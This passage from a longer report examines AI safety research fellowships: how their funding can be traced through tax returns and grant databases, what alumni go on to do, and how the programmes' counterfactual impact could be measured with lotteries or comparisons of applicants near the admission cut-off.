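It's much harder to say how much BERI paid to individual researchers. The figure could be anywhere from about $161,000, if every foreign grant went to an organisation and no contractor was a researcher, to about $1.6 million, if every foreign grant went to an individual and all the fees for programme work went to researchers. The original Schedule F would narrow this range because it separates grants to individuals from grants to organisations, which Civic Intelligence does not. It would still be unclear how much of the fees went to researchers. BERI had to itemise the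 fees because they exceeded 10% of expenses, but it only divided them into $857,972 for programmes and $52,317 for administration.

BERI's management expenses include $389,745 for "return of grant funds", which had nothing to do with the year's work. This was more than half of its management costs, so anyone judging BERI's overheads from its tax return would think them about twice as high as they were. The entry also shows that a charity listed in a funder's database as receiving a grant may later give some of the money back.

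### What organisations publish themselves

BERI's website links to its returns, audited accounts and annual reports, according to BERI's *Transparency*. The annual reports describe activities in words, so they are more useful than the returns for finding out what a fellowship involved.

An annual report can also be less precise than a tax return. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts total expenses at $5.1 million, with 71% spent on staff. The other 29%, or about $1.5 million, covers pay for seasonal research fellows as well as events, offices, contracted services and other costs. The fellows therefore received less than $1.5 million in total, but the report does not list their pay separately. The fellowship pages give the number of applications (6,089 in 2025, up from 638 in 2024) but not the number of fellows, so readers cannot estimate the stipend.

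LawAI's growth figures need checking because it appears to calculate them in two ways. It describes the rise from 638 to 4,971 summer applications as a "6.8x increase", apparently counting only the additional applications, although 4,971 is 7.8 times 638. For all seasonal fellowships, it gives the full ratio, 9.5.

GovAI counts its seasonal fellows in staff costs, but LawAI does not. This choice would explain part of any difference in the share of spending that each organisation devotes to staff. LawAI's return for 2025 could classify the fellows differently again, because the IRS has its own definitions.

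Comparing an organisation's own account with its return can be reassuring when both cover the same figure. In its report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project (now LawAI) said it needed at least $1.1 million to continue at the same level for another year. Its returns show that it spent $1,144,643 in 2022 and $1,116,668 in 2023. It raised only $963,314 in 2023, so it had to use some of its savings.

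In England and Wales, all but the smallest charities send their accounts to the Charity Commission, which publishes them online. Larger charities report their total grants to individuals separately from grants to institutions, and do not have to name the individuals. The accounts come with a trustees' report, which describes the year's work and may give the number of fellows.

The legal form of payment also affects where fellowships appear in British accounts. If a charity gave 30 fellows grants of £12,000 each, the £360,000 would probably appear in the note on grants. If it employed them, the same sum would be part of staff costs, along with the director's salary. Fellowships inside a university are even harder to find. The University of Oxford's accounts cover thousands of staff, so the six to eight research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute would have made no visible difference.

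### Grant databases and payout reports

Funders' databases often give more detail about a grant's purpose than the recipient's tax return does. Open Philanthropy lists $75,000 for LawAI's summer fellowship. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which compiles grants from tax returns, shows the same sum in the Good Ventures Foundation's 2024 return. In LawAI's own return, it would be a small part of $7,701,541 in contributions.

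LawAI's largest grant that year, $4,974,689 from National Philanthropic Trust, is much less informative. Its purpose is described only as "International". The trust manages donor-advised funds, accounts that donors pay into and then use to recommend grants to charities. Because the trust is legally the giver, the return names the trust, and the person who chose LawAI stays anonymous. Income on this scale is also a poor guide to spending, since LawAI spent only $2,055,293 in 2024.

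Besides changing the Cambridge entries, Open Philanthropy updated the amount of a $140,050 grant to BERI in August 2023, so it helps to note the date of any copy of the database.

The Long-Term Future Fund, the pool of donations that also supports individuals, has published reports that explain its decisions. Its *March 2017* (2017) gives the date and amount of a $14,838 grant to BERI, then describes where the idea came from and what BERI was for. It also shows that the fund paid less than a third of the $50,000 BERI's founder had requested, which no tax return shows. The fund has written about grants to named individuals in the same way, which is useful to other donors but can be uncomfortable for the people concerned.

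### The $210,000 for Stanford fellows

In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to BERI for stipends in Stanford's summer research fellowship. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021) lists the same grant as awarded in May, but Open Philanthropy called it "March 2021" support when it announced its next grant for the programme. Someone who combined the two databases and treated different months as different grants would count this one twice, for a total of $420,000.

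The money is hard to trace after that. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* shows no grant from Good Ventures in 2021, but it shows $703,000 from Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another manager of donor-advised funds, for "Public Safety". The $210,000 may be part of that sum. It may also be missing from Grantable, since the grants listed for 2021 add up to about $457,000 less than BERI's revenue of $2,796,484 that year.

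BERI's donor list could help, because it often names the person who advises a fund or controls a foundation instead of the legal donor. But it names only donors who have agreed to be named, and combines the others into a single figure for each year.

Even tracing the money to BERI would not show how the stipends reached the students. If BERI paid them directly as grants, the money would be on line 2 for students in the United States and line 3 for any abroad. If BERI gave the money to Stanford to distribute, it would be on line 1, and Schedule I would list the university but not the number of students. If the money arrived late in the year or some of it was left over, part of the spending could be in the 2022 return.

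Suppose the money did go through the community foundation and BERI then paid the students. Good Ventures would report a $210,000 grant to the community foundation, the community foundation would report a grant of the same amount to BERI, and BERI would report $210,000 in stipends. All three returns would be correct, but together they would show $630,000 in grants, although the students received only $210,000. If BERI had passed the money to Stanford first, a fourth return would bring the total to $840,000 without any change in what the students received.

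Double counting can also happen within a single database. Good Ventures lists the University of Chicago's 2025 fellowship grant on a page that also mentions the total shared with BERI. A program that collected every dollar amount on the page could record $625,528 instead of $380,800.

Money can also flow in both directions between charities. In 2023 BERI received $30,563 from Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, and made its $40,380 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was one of those projects at the time. The payments were probably unrelated, but adding up the two charities' expenses would still make the field look slightly larger than it was.

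Researchers can avoid double counting by counting each dollar at only one point. To find out what fellows received, they should count payments from the organisations that paid the fellows directly, and to find out what donors gave, they should count the original donations. To find the total spending of several organisations, they can add up the organisations' expenses and subtract the grants they made to each other. If a sponsor spends $1 million, including a $300,000 grant to a programme that spends $500,000, the two together spent $1.2 million. Donor-advised funds make donations harder to trace because the original donor may be unknown, but researchers can still count what fellows were paid.

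### Names and privacy

A reader couldn't learn from any of the schedules whether a charity had given a stipend to its director's friend. Publishing fellows' names would make this easier to check, which matters in a field where the same people often advise funders, mentor fellows and choose them. It would also let researchers follow what fellows did next without relying on the programme's own list of successful alumni. Private foundations already face a stricter rule than charities, because they must name each grant recipient on their return, Form 990-PF.

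But a public payment record can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A civil servant may not want colleagues to know that she considered leaving, and a researcher in an authoritarian country could get into trouble for taking American money to study AI policy. A 21-year-old who spent one summer researching human extinction may not want that to be the first thing employers find about him ten years later. If the funder also published its reasons for funding him, employers could read its opinion of his abilities.

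Removing names does not always protect fellows' privacy. If a charity has only one fellow in South Asia, Schedule F shows what that person received, and a group photograph on the charity's website may identify them. This matters less when every fellow gets the same advertised stipend, because the amount reveals nothing personal.

When a programme chooses fellows through open competition, it seems reasonable to publish their names only with their consent. Most of the public benefit would come from publishing the number of fellows, the stipend, the region where they lived when they applied, and the programme's rules on conflicts of interest. The case for publishing names is stronger when a fund negotiates a different amount with each person, because there is more room for favouritism and no advertised rate to compare the amounts with. Even then, the fund could make exceptions for people at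 risk and ask someone independent to check those grants.

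## Where fellows go afterwards

Most public information about fellows' careers comes from LinkedIn profiles and the programmes' own surveys. The headline figures for the share who stay in the field range from about 60% to 80%, but they cover different people at different times and are not all based on the same definition of the field.

### Fellows from nine programmes

The broadest source is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay chose programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos Network, Tarbell, Apart Labs, PIBBS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. He reviewed the profiles by hand and noted which other fellowships each person had done.

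He could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates they make up a third to a half of all alumni. The programmes' own totals are roughly consistent with that estimate, although some are more recent than his data. He found 218 of about 446 MATS alumni, 67 of Pivotal's 129, and 84 of the more than 200 people ERA has supported.

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The table shows the largest programmes in the data, along with Talos, which mainly arranges placements.

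| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |

The share of fellows who had done another fellowship before was only slightly higher than the share who did one after, which surprised Clay. The two totals would probably be similar whatever people's reasons for moving, because anyone who moves from one of the nine programmes to another has done a fellowship "after" the first and "before" the second.

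MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, while ERA fellows showed the reverse pattern. Clay concludes that ERA may be an earlier step that leads to other programmes. The MATS pattern is very unlikely to be chance, but the ERA pattern is based on only 25 people, 17 of whom did their other fellowship afterwards. If both orders were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine.

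Both shares are probably too low. People often leave less selective programmes off their profiles, which hides some earlier fellowships. Clay also included people who were still in a fellowship and had not yet had the chance to do another.

GovAI's strongest links are with ERA (13), IAPS (9) and Talos (7). These match MATS's links with three technical programmes, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, although MATS has nearly twice as many profiles as GovAI. Governance fellows therefore seem to move between programmes a good deal. The exact numbers are less reliable. Only four of the 12 IAPS fellows in the data had done another fellowship, so nine links with GovAI are possible only if Clay counted some moves twice or recorded some IAPS fellows only under GovAI. The links also combine both directions, so they do not show how many people went from ERA to GovAI or from GovAI to ERA.

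Clay also estimates that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He produced this figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement rather than a formal definition to decide who counted. He thinks it is roughly right but warns against treating it as a conclusion. It is similar to MATS's own figure, but a third of his profiles are from MATS, so the two are not fully independent.

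### What the programmes report

GovAI reports a lower figure, with about 60% of its alumni settled into a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields. GovAI counts technical AI safety as another field, so a fellow who moved into it would not count towards GovAI's 60% but could count towards Clay's 80%.

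The 60% figure describes earlier, smaller cohorts. It cannot include any of GovAI's 81 fellows from 2025, because none had been out of the programme for a year when GovAI wrote its report. GovAI will not know until well into 2027 whether the roughly 100 fellows it planned for 2026 find jobs at the same rate. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers and plans to use it to improve recruitment, selection and career support.

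In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, the last of which was in summer 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46%, replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend or limiting the damage if they don't. Another 29% did alignment research independently. MATS adds the two to get 78%. Independent research can be a well-funded choice or something people do while looking for a job, so the 49% is a better guide to how many had found a position.

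MATS has since advertised a figure of 80%, but has not always said which alumni it covers. When recruiting for its ninth round, MATS applied the figure to alumni who had graduated before 2025. In its call for summer 2026, it left out the date, claiming that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and gave a total of 446 fellows. A reader could easily take that to mean 357 people working in the field. If the 446 include the 77 fellows from winter 2024–25 and the 98 from summer 2025, the original claim covered only about 271 people, of whom about 217 were in the field. MATS included the date again in a later mailing-list announcement.

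Anthropic's figure of over 35% is narrower because it covers only fellows who joined the company. Many others took safety jobs elsewhere, so the share who stayed in the field must be higher.

ERA and Pivotal publish the names of employers instead of rates. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 people, including four at GovAI and three at Britain's AI Security Institute. ERA chose them because they work on risks from advanced AI, so the list doesn't show what the other 170 or more alumni do. It is also slightly out of date. It places Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at GovAI, but she now works at Microsoft, according to a longer profile on the same page.

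The successes Pivotal lists for its alumni include jobs at several employers, places on some doctoral programmes and another fellowship, Anthropic's. Pivotal also credits its alumni with founding PRISM Evals, which a MATS alumnus reported founding in the 2024 survey. Both claims can be true, since one founder may have done both programmes or two founders may have come from different ones. But adding up the programmes' achievements would count PRISM twice.

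IAPS has published the next steps of all 12 fellows in its first cohort, which finished in October 2024. Five had new jobs, including three who had joined The Future Society, a non-profit they had already worked with during the fellowship. A sixth was due to join a non-profit after finishing his degree. Three were continuing their existing work. Of the other three, one was going to a fellowship at RAND alongside his PhD, one had a mixture of visiting and research roles, and one was planning to look for a job in British AI policy.

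| Group | People covered | When | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine programmes | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Varies, includes current fellows | Work in AI safety, by Clay's judgement | About 80% |
| GovAI | Number not given | One year after | Longer-term role in AI governance | About 60% |
| MATS, first four cohorts | 72 survey replies | Several months to about two years after | Alignment job, internship or independent research | 78% |
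| Anthropic | Past cohorts | Any time after | Full-time safety job at Anthropic | Over 35% |
| IAPS, 2024 | All 12 fellows | Soon after | New job started or agreed | 50% |

### Why the figures differ

A fellowship's success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. The 50% in the last row of the table counts only new jobs. If any work or study related to AI policy counted, the rate for the same IAPS cohort would be 92% (11 of 12).

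The timing of a survey also affects its results. MATS followed up a group of 36 fellows about five months after they finished a four-month extension in July 2024. Of the 18 who replied, 61% worked full-time on AI safety, 22% did some safety-related work, and three people (17%) had no paid position. Five months is long enough for a lack of income to be worrying, but some fellows may have been between jobs. A survey two years later might find more people in permanent posts, and more who had given up. GovAI checks everyone after one year, which makes cohorts easier to compare.

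Including current fellows raises the rate, because they are almost by definition working on AI safety. If 100 of Clay's 647 people were still fellows and he counted all of them as being in the field, the rate among those who had finished would be about 76% instead of 80%.

The problem could be greater in a survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025. MATS (2026), the unsigned set of analyses, gives results for 106 respondents by cohort. Thirty-three of them came from the summer 2025 round or its extension, so they had barely finished or were still taking part. All but one reported working for an AI safety organisation. The writer warns that the survey mostly reached engaged and successful alumni.

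People who have left the field may have less reason to answer a survey, or to keep a three-month fellowship on their LinkedIn profile. A reader of Clay's post suggested this as one explanation for the missing MATS alumni. The reader also thought some senior people might have removed MATS from their profiles to avoid messages from strangers, which would bias the data the other way.

The 2024 MATS survey shows how much missing replies could matter. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in total and about 85 did not reply. Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who work in alignment, and *q* the share among everyone else. The overall share is

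*rs* + (1 − *r*)*q*

MATS's figure of 78% working in alignment applies to all alumni only if it also applies to those who did not reply to the survey. If non-respondents were half as likely to work in alignment (39%), the overall share would be about 57%. If none of them worked in alignment, it would be 36%. That is the minimum, but it is too pessimistic, since busy researchers ignore surveys too. The 39% assumption is more believable, though nobody has tested it. A programme could test it by looking up or telephoning 20 people who had not replied.

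### Fellows who join AI companies

Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced AI systems) outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. This is only a partial answer to a reader who had asked how many alumni worked for the companies creating the risks, and in which jobs. The estimate excludes everyone on a safety team, is not broken down by company, and comes from the same quick exercise as the 80% figure.

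In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two more people gave the same answer in September, too late for the published statistics. Including them brings the total to three out of 74, or 4%.

Even these three people are hard to classify. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, but one also worked on alignment. The third was at a start-up programme and described the work as boosting AI safety. In the original survey, the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs was 35 to one, counting internships but not independent researchers. MATS later put the ratio at eight to one.

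MATS (2026) reports a much higher share, with 50% to 100% of respondents in each cohort at a frontier company. These figures may be a coding error, as they are hard to reconcile with the same table, which shows nearly all respondents working for AI safety organisations.

Governance fellows usually take different jobs from technical fellows. GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the destinations of its 2025 fellows, and one of the 12 IAPS fellows became a programme manager for responsible AI at Microsoft. Grouping alumni by employer would put a policy researcher at DeepMind in the same category as an engineer who trains its models.

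Whether a move to an AI company is a success also depends on what one thinks of the company. People who believe Anthropic makes AI safer will be pleased that it hires so many of its fellows, while people who think every frontier company is speeding up a dangerous race may count the same hires as a loss, even those on safety teams. Programmes could leave this judgement to readers by publishing how many alumni work at each company and what kind of work they do.

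### Why some people do a second fellowship

Clay thinks it is inefficient that more than 10% of fellows do another fellowship after one that should have prepared them for a job. There may be too few jobs, in which case paying for more fellowships mostly adds to the number of people waiting for one, and the money might do more good as salaries. Or people may need more than three months to change career, in which case longer fellowships or individual grants would help them.

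The MATS extension group provides some evidence of a queue. Almost all the fellows who answered a survey at the end wanted to join an existing safety organisation. Many had hoped to work at a frontier company, but the later follow-up found no clear case of one succeeding. A few were considering another round of MATS as their "best, realistic option". MATS blamed the unemployment partly on a shortage of positions for interested researchers. It also mentioned weak backup plans and gaps in technical skill, which more vacancies would not fix.

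There is evidence from the same group that three months is too short. Almost all of them had extended their fellowships because they felt their research was only just gaining momentum after ten weeks. A lawyer new to AI might spend one fellowship learning the subject and need a second to write something an employer can judge. One reader of Clay's post compared taking more than one fellowship to trying several internships before graduating, and did not think it was particularly bad.

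Claire Dennis's career fits either explanation. She came to ERA from a master's degree in public affairs and studied what role the United Nations could play in governing AI. She then pursued opportunities with the UN and the US government, later became a Research Scholar at GovAI, and went on to Microsoft. GovAI gave her more experience, but this outline doesn't show whether she would have skipped it if a government job had come up first.

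MATS receives many more people from other fellowships than it sends on to them, which suggests that people use earlier programmes to prepare for it. If people were only waiting for a job, they might take whatever fellowship was available, and each programme would then have similar numbers arriving from other fellowships and leaving for them. But people who were only waiting for a job could also produce this imbalance if a first fellowship helped them win a place at a more selective one.

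Extensions also affect the comparison, because most MATS fellows now stay for another six months and so may get from one programme what an ERA fellow gets from two. The reader who made the internship comparison says that about 10% of each MATS cohort has done MATS before. Clay's count of other fellowships may miss these people.

Job postings give limited evidence of how many openings there are for graduates. Weronika (2026), a fellow in Astra's field-building track, analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of these, 890 listed policy skills, including 118 leadership positions that few new fellows could fill. Excluding those positions leaves about 257 postings a year. If governance fellowships produce around 500 graduates a year, as the rough guess of "mid-hundreds" suggests, there are about two graduates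 for each of these postings, before counting other applicants.

This is weak evidence of a queue for jobs, because employers fill many jobs without advertising them and one posting can cover several positions. Some fellows also return to an existing job or degree, so they aren't competing for these vacancies.

The most useful evidence would be a record of what people applied for before they started a second fellowship. Someone who applied for 20 jobs and received no offers was probably filling time until they could find a job, unlike someone who turned down a suitable job or didn't apply for any because they wanted more training. Programmes could also ask whether the second fellowship covered a new subject and whether the person came back mainly for mentoring or money.

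Changes over time would also help explain why people repeat fellowships. If the reason is a shortage of jobs, repeat fellowships should become more common when cohorts grow faster than vacancies, and more people should leave a second fellowship early to take a job. If people need longer to change career, the share who repeat should depend less on the job market, and should fall when a programme extends its placements from three months to nine. LinkedIn can provide many of the dates but not the unsuccessful applications, so programmes would have to ask fellows about those. GovAI could add the question to its new alumni database and ask it again a year after each fellowship ends.

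## How much the programmes themselves cause

A fellowship that selects its fellows well can report a high placement rate even if it teaches them nothing. Programmes look for able people who are already interested in the subject, and some of them would have found work in the field without any help. Suppose 80% of a programme's fellows are in the field two years later, and 70% would have been there anyway. The programme then raised the share by 10 percentage points, which is its counterfactual effect.

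Nobody can observe the 70%, because the same person cannot both do a fellowship and miss it. Comparing people before and after doesn't solve this problem. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares how many participants worked on AI safety when they joined the course with how many did later. Only 18 of the 342 people offered places were in the field at the start, so almost any later count would look like a success. But these people had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment, and some would have moved into the field without it. An evaluator needs to compare participants with similar people who did not take part.

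### What the programmes publish

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, looked for such comparisons in the public material of 17 programmes and found none (*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, 2026). She used AI to search for the figures, then checked each one against the live page.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
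| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

Her list includes MATS, ERA, Astra, Talos, Horizon and Anthropic's fellowship, as well as organisations that mainly run courses, such as BlueDot, but it does not include GovAI, Pivotal or IAPS. The zero in the first row therefore does not cover every governance fellowship, although GovAI's 60% placement rate has no comparison group either.

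Thomas-Walters estimates that donors have put at least $70 million into these programmes, and she noticed that the better-funded ones tended to publish less. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot has raised $35 million and claims that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or explain how it counted. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments on the post that the camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded organisations had less reason to. He is probably right, but that means the strongest public evidence comes from a programme that major funders had declined to support.

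A fellowship can also help someone get a job without adding anyone to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good person, the programme has only changed who does the work. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this. The nearest example Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, which reported that employers had hired 15 people they had not otherwise been considering.

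### Drawing lots

The most reliable way to measure the effect on fellows is a lottery. A programme with 120 places could offer 60 to the applicants it is surest about, then draw lots for the other 60 among 120 people it would be about equally happy to take. Eighteen months later, someone who does not know who won the draw would count how many of the winners and losers work in the field. Only chance separates the two groups, so a gap too large for chance must come from the offer of a place.

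Researchers have to count everyone in the group the draw put them in, even winners who turned the place down and losers who got into another programme. Leaving these people out would bring back selection bias, because they may differ from the rest.

Selection is too noisy to rank good candidates reliably, so luck already decides many of the last places, and an open lottery at least makes that clear to applicants. People may object that a lottery is unfair to those who lose, and one reader of the post thought it would be savage at a critical point in someone's career. Another suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had reached the draw. A more serious limit is that the design doesn't measure the programme's effect on the 60 people admitted without a draw.

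### Applicants on either side of the cut-off

Programmes can get some of the benefits of a lottery from records they already hold. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, since the two groups are probably very similar. It would work like this:

1. The programme chooses a measure of success and a date before anyone looks at the results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.
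2. It takes the applicants whose scores were slightly above or slightly below the cut-off.
3. A researcher finds out what they are all doing, mostly from LinkedIn and published papers, ideally without knowing who got in.
4. The gap between the two groups is the estimate of the programme's effect.

Suppose there are 30 people on each side, and 75% of those who got in are in the field compared with 55% of those who missed. The gap is 20 points. With *n* people on each side and shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the field, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

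(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

Here that gives 20 points plus or minus about 24, or from −4 to +44. The programme's true effect could be more than twice the estimate, or it could be zero. A study this small would also fail to distinguish a true effect of 20 points from zero about six times in ten.

The study would need about 85 people on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, and about 325 on each side for a 10-point gap, from 65% to 75%. Few programmes have 85 fellows in a cohort. Even with a cohort of 120, the study would have to include nearly three-quarters of the fellows, most of whom were not close to the cut-off. It would therefore have to pool several cohorts or programmes, which makes the estimate more precise but produces an average that may not describe any one programme.

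The full version of this method, regression discontinuity, allows for the fact that people above the line have slightly higher scores. It fits the equation

*Y* = *a* + *τD* + *b*(*S* − *c*) + *gD*(*S* − *c*) + error

*Y* is 1 for someone who ends up in the field and 0 for anyone else. *S* is the application score, *c* is the cut-off, and *D* is 1 for people at or above it. The terms *b* and *g* let the chance of success rise with the score at different rates on each side of the cut-off, and *τ* is the jump in that chance at the cut-off. If the people who got in scored four points higher on average, and each point went with one extra percentage point of success, selection would account for four of the 20 percentage points in the example. Correcting for selection this way typically requires several times as many people as a lottery.

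Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out also requires a score and a clear cutoff, which not every programme has. ML4Good sometimes accepts everyone who meets a fixed standard, so its cutoff then depends on a judgement of quality rather than the number of places left. At MATS, each mentor ranks applicants separately, but the programme could still compare the last person each mentor accepted with the next on that mentor's list. The 63 applicants it waitlisted in summer 2026 would be a natural place to start. Past applicants gave their details for a selection decision, so Thomas-Walters says programmes would need new consent or a documented legal justification to use those details in research. Future application forms could include a tick box for this consent.

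The answer would also depend on what happened to the applicants who missed out, since many apply elsewhere. If 30% of them got into another fellowship that was just as good, the 20-point gap would understate the effect of doing any fellowship, which would be nearly 29 points (20 divided by 0.7). The lower figure measures what one programme adds in a field with plenty of others, while the higher one is more useful for deciding whether the field needs fellowships at all.

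Competition for jobs causes the opposite error, making a fellowship seem to add more people to the field than it does. If a fellow and an applicant who narrowly missed a place compete for the same job, and the fellow gets it because her mentor recommended her, the study records one success and one failure. Without the fellowship, the other applicant might have got the job, and the field would be the same size. This problem also affects studies that assign places by lottery, and only employers can help to solve it, for example by telling researchers whom they would have hired instead.

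### Asking the fellows

Surveys are much easier than either of these designs. A programme asks its alumni what they would have done without it and compares their answers with what they actually did. But alumni can only guess, and they may overstate the programme's effect out of gratitude or understate it out of pride.

In the 2024 alumni survey by MATS, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This combined figure is hard to use because "possibly" could mean a 20% chance and "probably" a 90% chance. The answers about speed are more informative. 10% of alumni said MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Of those who had got past a first job interview, only 8% said MATS had not contributed.

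Some alumni thought they had lost something by taking part in MATS. One would otherwise have spent the time improving at programming. Another had become less interested in AI safety after feeling out of place, though they did not blame MATS alone. A third, whom a comparison of placement rates would count as a success, had moved into technical research because of MATS and was unsure whether this was a good thing.

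Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That may be true, but the answer is better evidence about the stipend than about the programme. Someone might work unpaid for three months because she could not get a good mentor any other way.

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done without the programme, and let them choose more than one answer. Independent alignment research without a mentor was chosen by 24%, and a job at a technology company outside alignment by 21%. This suggests that some fellows were already heading into alignment research and that the programme may have drawn others in.

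A later survey asked how MATS had helped. According to the unsigned set of analyses titled "MATS", 32 respondents named better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The writer concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but skills were the most common single answer, so this is true only if the other categories are added together. The distinction matters because a stronger CV may only help a participant get a job ahead of someone else, without adding to the field as better research skills would.

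Programmes could make these surveys more trustworthy by asking applicants, before any decisions, what they will do if they are rejected. Most applicants will be rejected, and the programme can later check how many did what they predicted. If 60% of rejected applicants had said they would find another way into the field and only 30% did, fellows probably also overestimate their chances of entering the field without the programme.

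### The argument with MATS

Kidd did not think that MATS should run a lottery, mainly because he expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) within a few years and worries that even slightly worse fellows would waste the best mentors' time. He also doubts that MATS could impose a lottery, because mentors volunteer and choose their own fellows. He sees mentors as the programme's main clients and thinks good mentors are much scarcer than good fellows.

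The point about mentors is a strong objection to assigning fellows at random, but it doesn't rule out every lottery. A mentor who had one place left and couldn't decide between two people could let MATS toss a coin. If 85 mentors did this over a few rounds, the study would be about the right size, and no mentor would have to take anyone they didn't want. But mentors are volunteers, and it might be hard to persuade 85 of them to say they had no preference.

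The urgency argument does not apply to the comparison near the cut-off, as Thomas-Walters pointed out to Kidd. The comparison uses applicants from past rounds, so it would not affect current fellows or mentors. Kidd also objected that the most important results, such as new organisations and leading research posts, take six to 18 months to appear. But that time has already passed for people who applied in 2023 or 2024.

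Kidd also replied that Coefficient Giving had made several very detailed investigations into MATS's impact but never published them. He thought they might be better than an independent study, because judging AI safety research takes expertise that few evaluators have. The funder's staff do seem convinced. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, a 2025 post by Julian Hazell of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, describes the return on these programmes as surprisingly high. It illustrates the case with sharply rising application numbers, which are good evidence of demand but not of effect.

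Critics in the discussion replied that a grantmaker chooses the best of the available grants, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished work includes a comparison group, and even if it does, smaller donors and other programmes cannot use it while it stays private. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, and said he would pay for one if MATS did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

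An independent team would also address a weakness in Thomas-Walters's proposal. A reader with experience in global health noted that a programme could run the comparison on its own data and publish the result only if it was good. Publicly registering the plan first would make that much harder. The same reader suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. At that price, 85 replies would cost $4,250, about a tenth of the cost of one extra place at MATS.

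### Benefits that a placement rate misses

MATS's stated aim is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, so Kidd would not see it as a failure if a fellow would eventually have joined the field anyway. An evaluator can measure speed by recording how many months each fellow and each narrowly rejected applicant took to find a first job, instead of only checking where they were on one date. If half of a cohort of 100 fellows started six months earlier than they otherwise would have, the programme would add 25 years of work, even if all of them would eventually have joined the field.

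Fellowships also save employers time on recruiting, even when the fellows would have found other jobs in the field. An organisation with two staff and 400 applicants can start with the people a mentor has watched for three months. Thomas-Walters accepted this point and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

A fellowship may help a fellow by discouraging them from entering the field. ERA (2023) wanted fellows to test whether research on existential risk suited them, and expected some to decide that it did not. Someone who finds this out in eight weeks has avoided a much bigger mistake, but counts as a failure in the placement rate.

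The hardest benefit to measure is the effect on a few exceptional people. MATS staff wrote after the summer 2023 round that the top one to five fellows might account for most of its impact. An organiser with experience of ML4Good said that courses of about 15 people were run mostly for the best three, whom nobody could identify with certainty in advance. Comparing applicants near the admission cut-off would give organisers almost no information about the effect on those three.

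Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. That is a good objection to a programme claiming credit for their whole careers, but a small change in an exceptional career can still matter a lot. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he co-founded, would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that may matter more than whether the 120th fellow found a job. No statistical test can settle a claim about one organisation, but a researcher could separately ask its other founders and first donors what they think would have happened without MATS.

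### Evaluations of AI Safety Camp, ERA and ML4Good

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers in project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* followed 101 people from three of its online rounds. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting their camp project. The evaluators then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight of the 101 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

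Arb Research also surveyed people from all the rounds and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the 249 participants. Four respondents called the camp pivotal, which is 17% of those who replied, or 1.6% of all participants if it was pivotal for no one else. Based on all its evidence, Arb Research estimated the share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

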